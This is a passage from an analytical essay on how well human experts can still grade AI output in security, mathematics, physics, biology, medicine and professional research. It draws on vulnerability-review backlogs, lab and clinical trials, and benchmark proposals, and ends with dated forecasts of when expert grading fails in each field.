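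In computer security, experts can still grade AI output competently, but there are far too few of them. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give outside partners its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. By 2 November it had counted 37,966 possible flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, reports that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed.

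The reviewers had finished 5,008 vulnerability candidates by 26 August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), so they got through about 20 a day from then until November. New candidates arrived at about 215 a day between 8 September and 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Even if no more arrived, the reviewers would need over four years to clear the backlog at about 20 a day. Anthropic describes itself in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings.

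VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The first number understates the repairs, because KIberblick found 629 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. An unfixed flaw may also have been graded already, since a maintainer may have confirmed it but not had time to repair it.

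Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains that projects can also ask for reports that no person has reviewed, which leaves the grading to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and analysed 34, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of those 34, he found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed 6 as low severity, while 9 still awaited a verdict.

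That record looks much worse than 94.2%, partly because Anthropic counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Between 26 August and 2 November, confirmed flaws also rose by 1,433 while reviewed candidates rose by only 1,368, so Anthropic must have revised some earlier verdicts or changed its counting rule. Severity is even harder to agree on. In one comparison cited by KIberblick, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

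Maintainers also now have less time for grading, even if the flaws are no harder to judge. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. There is a case for hurrying, because attackers can use AI to find the same flaws.

### Mathematics and theoretical physics

In mathematics, checking short answers against a key or verifying Lean proofs takes little expert time, but grading prose proofs takes a lot. At First Proof's pace of about 12 hours for a solution of up to 12 pages, a panel with 40 hours could referee at most about 40 pages.

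Physicists can't use Lean to check most of their work, because their arguments often rely on approximations justified by physical intuition rather than proof. Instead, they can check that a formula for a moving object reduces to the familiar one at low speed, or test a predicted value with a simulation. These checks catch many errors in a short answer, but a long derivation can pass all of them and still contain a bad assumption.

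Experiments may take decades to settle a theoretical claim, as with the Higgs boson, which physicists proposed in 1964 and detected in 2012. Short questions with answer keys can be graded much more reliably, since specialists could repair nearly all the faulty ones they found in two research-level benchmarks.

### Laboratory biology

A lab test can grade a narrow biological claim without anyone judging the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had its models design small proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, an early step in developing some drugs. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 (27%) worked, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026).

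Such tests take weeks and aren't always decisive. Anthropic dropped a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together, which made the data inconclusive. Comparing models also takes many tests. When two models worked on all their targets at once, their success rates were 26.7% and 22.6%. Each model had only roughly 400 designs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Open-ended discoveries are much harder to grade. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously undescribed enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. A long run of repeated DNA beside the enzyme's gene resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. The agents scored 3,564 candidate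 families and sent people 19 reports.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that expert inspection doesn't scale with the data, which doubles every four years. People can easily read 19 reports, but to find out how many real discoveries the agents discarded, they would have to examine the other candidates.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the system's function is unknown, and it was still unknown in early October. Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the lab that the repeats produce a set of distinct RNA molecules, but hadn't yet shown that the enzyme was active. An expert could therefore grade the claim that the system exists, but not a claim about what it does or how useful it will be.

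Lab work can't settle who made the CRISPR-like discovery first, either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it essentially the same finding as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, but he did not allege deliberate copying (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them.

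### Medicine

Doctors can check the answer to a short medical question against a guideline or a confirmed diagnosis. They agree less about open-ended advice, but they can also grade an AI system by what happens to patients.

A Swedish trial did this for breast screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists without it. A cancer that the readers missed could show itself before the next screening, so the researchers could calculate:

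sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + cancers found between screenings)

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Pathologists still had to confirm each cancer from a tissue sample, but no panel had to decide who had read each of 106,000 mammograms correctly.

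The outcome still needs interpretation. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI. Combined with the two sensitivities, this implies that for every 100 cancers in the comparison group, the AI group had about 21 more found at screening and only 3 fewer found between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced years later, and some might never have caused harm. Researchers can distinguish the two only with longer follow-up.

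The 12% reduction wasn't statistically significant either. Fewer than 2 women in 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, so a trial would need over a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

The trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and these results appeared in January 2026, nearly five years later. By then, AI developers had released many newer systems. Trials can be faster when the outcome comes quickly, such as death within a month of an emergency, but researchers still have to recruit patients. An outcome trial can show whether a particular way of using AI helps patients, but it is too slow to rank each new model.

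### Professional work and research judgement

For short office tasks, professionals can still compare two outputs, although they often disagree. However capable models become, the client will remain the final authority on some matters, such as whether a chart suits the audience. The risk is in faults a client wouldn't notice, such as a contract clause that causes trouble only if a supplier goes bankrupt. Over a long project, the client's own success is a poor guide to the quality of the work because it depends on so much else.

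Research judgement can't be checked mechanically, and few people are qualified to assess it. In TASTE, researchers agreed with the preferred choice between two proposals in an estimated 77% of pairs. If the preferred proposal were always the better one, they would reject the worse proposal in 77% of pairs and the better one in 23%, a difference of 54 points. But those preferences are opinions, so the true difference is unknown.

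More information doesn't always resolve experts' uncertainty. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's reviewers used confidential evidence to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both the reviewers and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside experts can't repeat the assessment.

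People still judge some things better than models do. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But no experiment can settle a philosophical argument, so this result also depends on human opinion.

### Burnham's case that grading will last

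Greg Burnham of Epoch AI is more optimistic. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), he argues that the usual design for a reasoning benchmark is obsolete, but that evaluators need to change only one of its features. The old tasks were text-only, took experts a few hours and were easy to grade, and experts did them better than AI.

If models overtake experts, evaluators can set tasks that nobody knows how to do but that a program can check. They can also ask for the best possible result, such as the fastest program, so that scores can keep improving after a model matches the human record. For work that programs can't check, evaluators can use the judging that people already do of each other's work. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions. Burnham suggests having models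 try to win a best-paper award, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest.

Tasks that a program can check work best in mathematics and software, but they can also work in parts of physics. For many quantum systems, the energy calculated for any proposed state can't be below the true minimum, so a lower calculated energy is always a better answer. A physicist can therefore rank two answers without knowing the minimum. In biology, a lab can measure how tightly a protein binds, although the result takes weeks.

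These program-scored tests would let researchers keep measuring AI, but experts would no longer judge the answers. The tests also leave out whatever a program can't measure. For example, a model could write the fastest code on record, but maintainers might not be able to understand it.

Borrowed judging preserves human grading, and it is the more useful proposal for law, other professional work and research. But it has the same limits as its judges. Olympiad judges can't separate two systems that both earn all 42 points. A best-paper committee judges finished work, so an award is weak evidence that its members could have picked the project in advance. METR's maintainers were also a borrowed panel, and they rejected nearly a third of the changes their own projects had accepted.

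Volume is also a problem. Suppose a law review accepts 20% of one model's articles and 30% of another's. Evaluators would need about 290 submissions from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Editors would have to read 580 extra articles for one comparison, and existing institutions may not tolerate that. KIberblick reports that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only if they are made publicly, because of an "avalanche" of reports.

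Neither proposal helps much with grading open-ended medical advice. No program can tell whether advice was right for a patient, and doctors don't routinely grade one another's consultations. Evaluators could use the hospital committees that review deaths and complications, but those committees mostly see cases that went badly.

### An ordering, with dates

The dates below are the author's estimates for the hardest open-ended work that leading models can usefully attempt. They apply the threshold from the software forecasting question to every field. A panel of three with 40 hours per item fails if its rejection rate for faulty outputs is less than 50 percentage points above its rejection rate for sound ones. The panel can use ordinary software, including tests and Lean, but not AI. When choosing between two research plans, the panel fails if it picks the better one less than 75% of the time.

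| Open-ended work | Estimated date | Chance that the date falls in this range | Observation that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research judgement | Already, or by the end of 2028 | 65% | Later if experts pick the plan that turns out better at least 75% of the time |
| Software | Mid-2027 to 2030 | 60% | Later if engineers catch as many planted errors in 20 hours as in 40 |
| Mathematics, prose only | 2027 to 2030 | 55% | Earlier if many proofs that referees passed need real repairs in Lean |
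| Theoretical physics | 2027 to 2032 | 50% | Later if physicists can put most derivations into a proof checker |
| Medicine | 2027 to 2033 | 40% | Earlier if doctors miss most planted errors in new models' advice |
| Professional work | 2028 to 2034 | 40% | Earlier if clients often approve work that later proves seriously wrong |
| Laboratory biology | 2029 to 2036 | 40% | Later if labs learn to test claims about function within weeks |
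| Mathematics in Lean | After 2036 | 75% | Earlier if specialists often approve formal statements of the wrong theorem |

The software range starts from the labour forecast, which put the limit between summer 2027 and January 2028. It extends to 2030 because Naam found much slower growth on OpenAI's internal work than on METR's tasks. Two doublings of First Proof's 12-page maximum would make prose proofs too long for a 40-hour panel to read. Physics has a later end date because physicists can often test a result without following every step.

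The forecast for medicine has a wide range because the evidence conflicts. In HealthBench, doctors failed to improve newer models' answers, which suggests that they may already miss faults, but most answers are short enough to check carefully in 40 hours. The forecast for professional work is slightly later because Epoch AI's staff could still find serious faults in the strongest models' work in November 2026.

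Laboratory biology loses reliable human grading late because slow experiments limit the models as well as the graders. A model can propose thousands of functions for an enzyme in a day, but it can't build on the right one until somebody has tested it.

For short questions with an answer key, the author would set the ranges for software, physics, medicine, professional work and biology about three years later, because checking a short answer doesn't take longer when models can handle longer projects. The author has low confidence in this adjustment, since it assumes wrong short answers won't become much more convincing.

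The order of the fields is more reliable than the dates, because a change in the overall pace of AI progress would shift most of the date ranges in the same direction. Research judgement is the exception. Experts may already fall below the 75% mark there, and better models would make that harder to discover.
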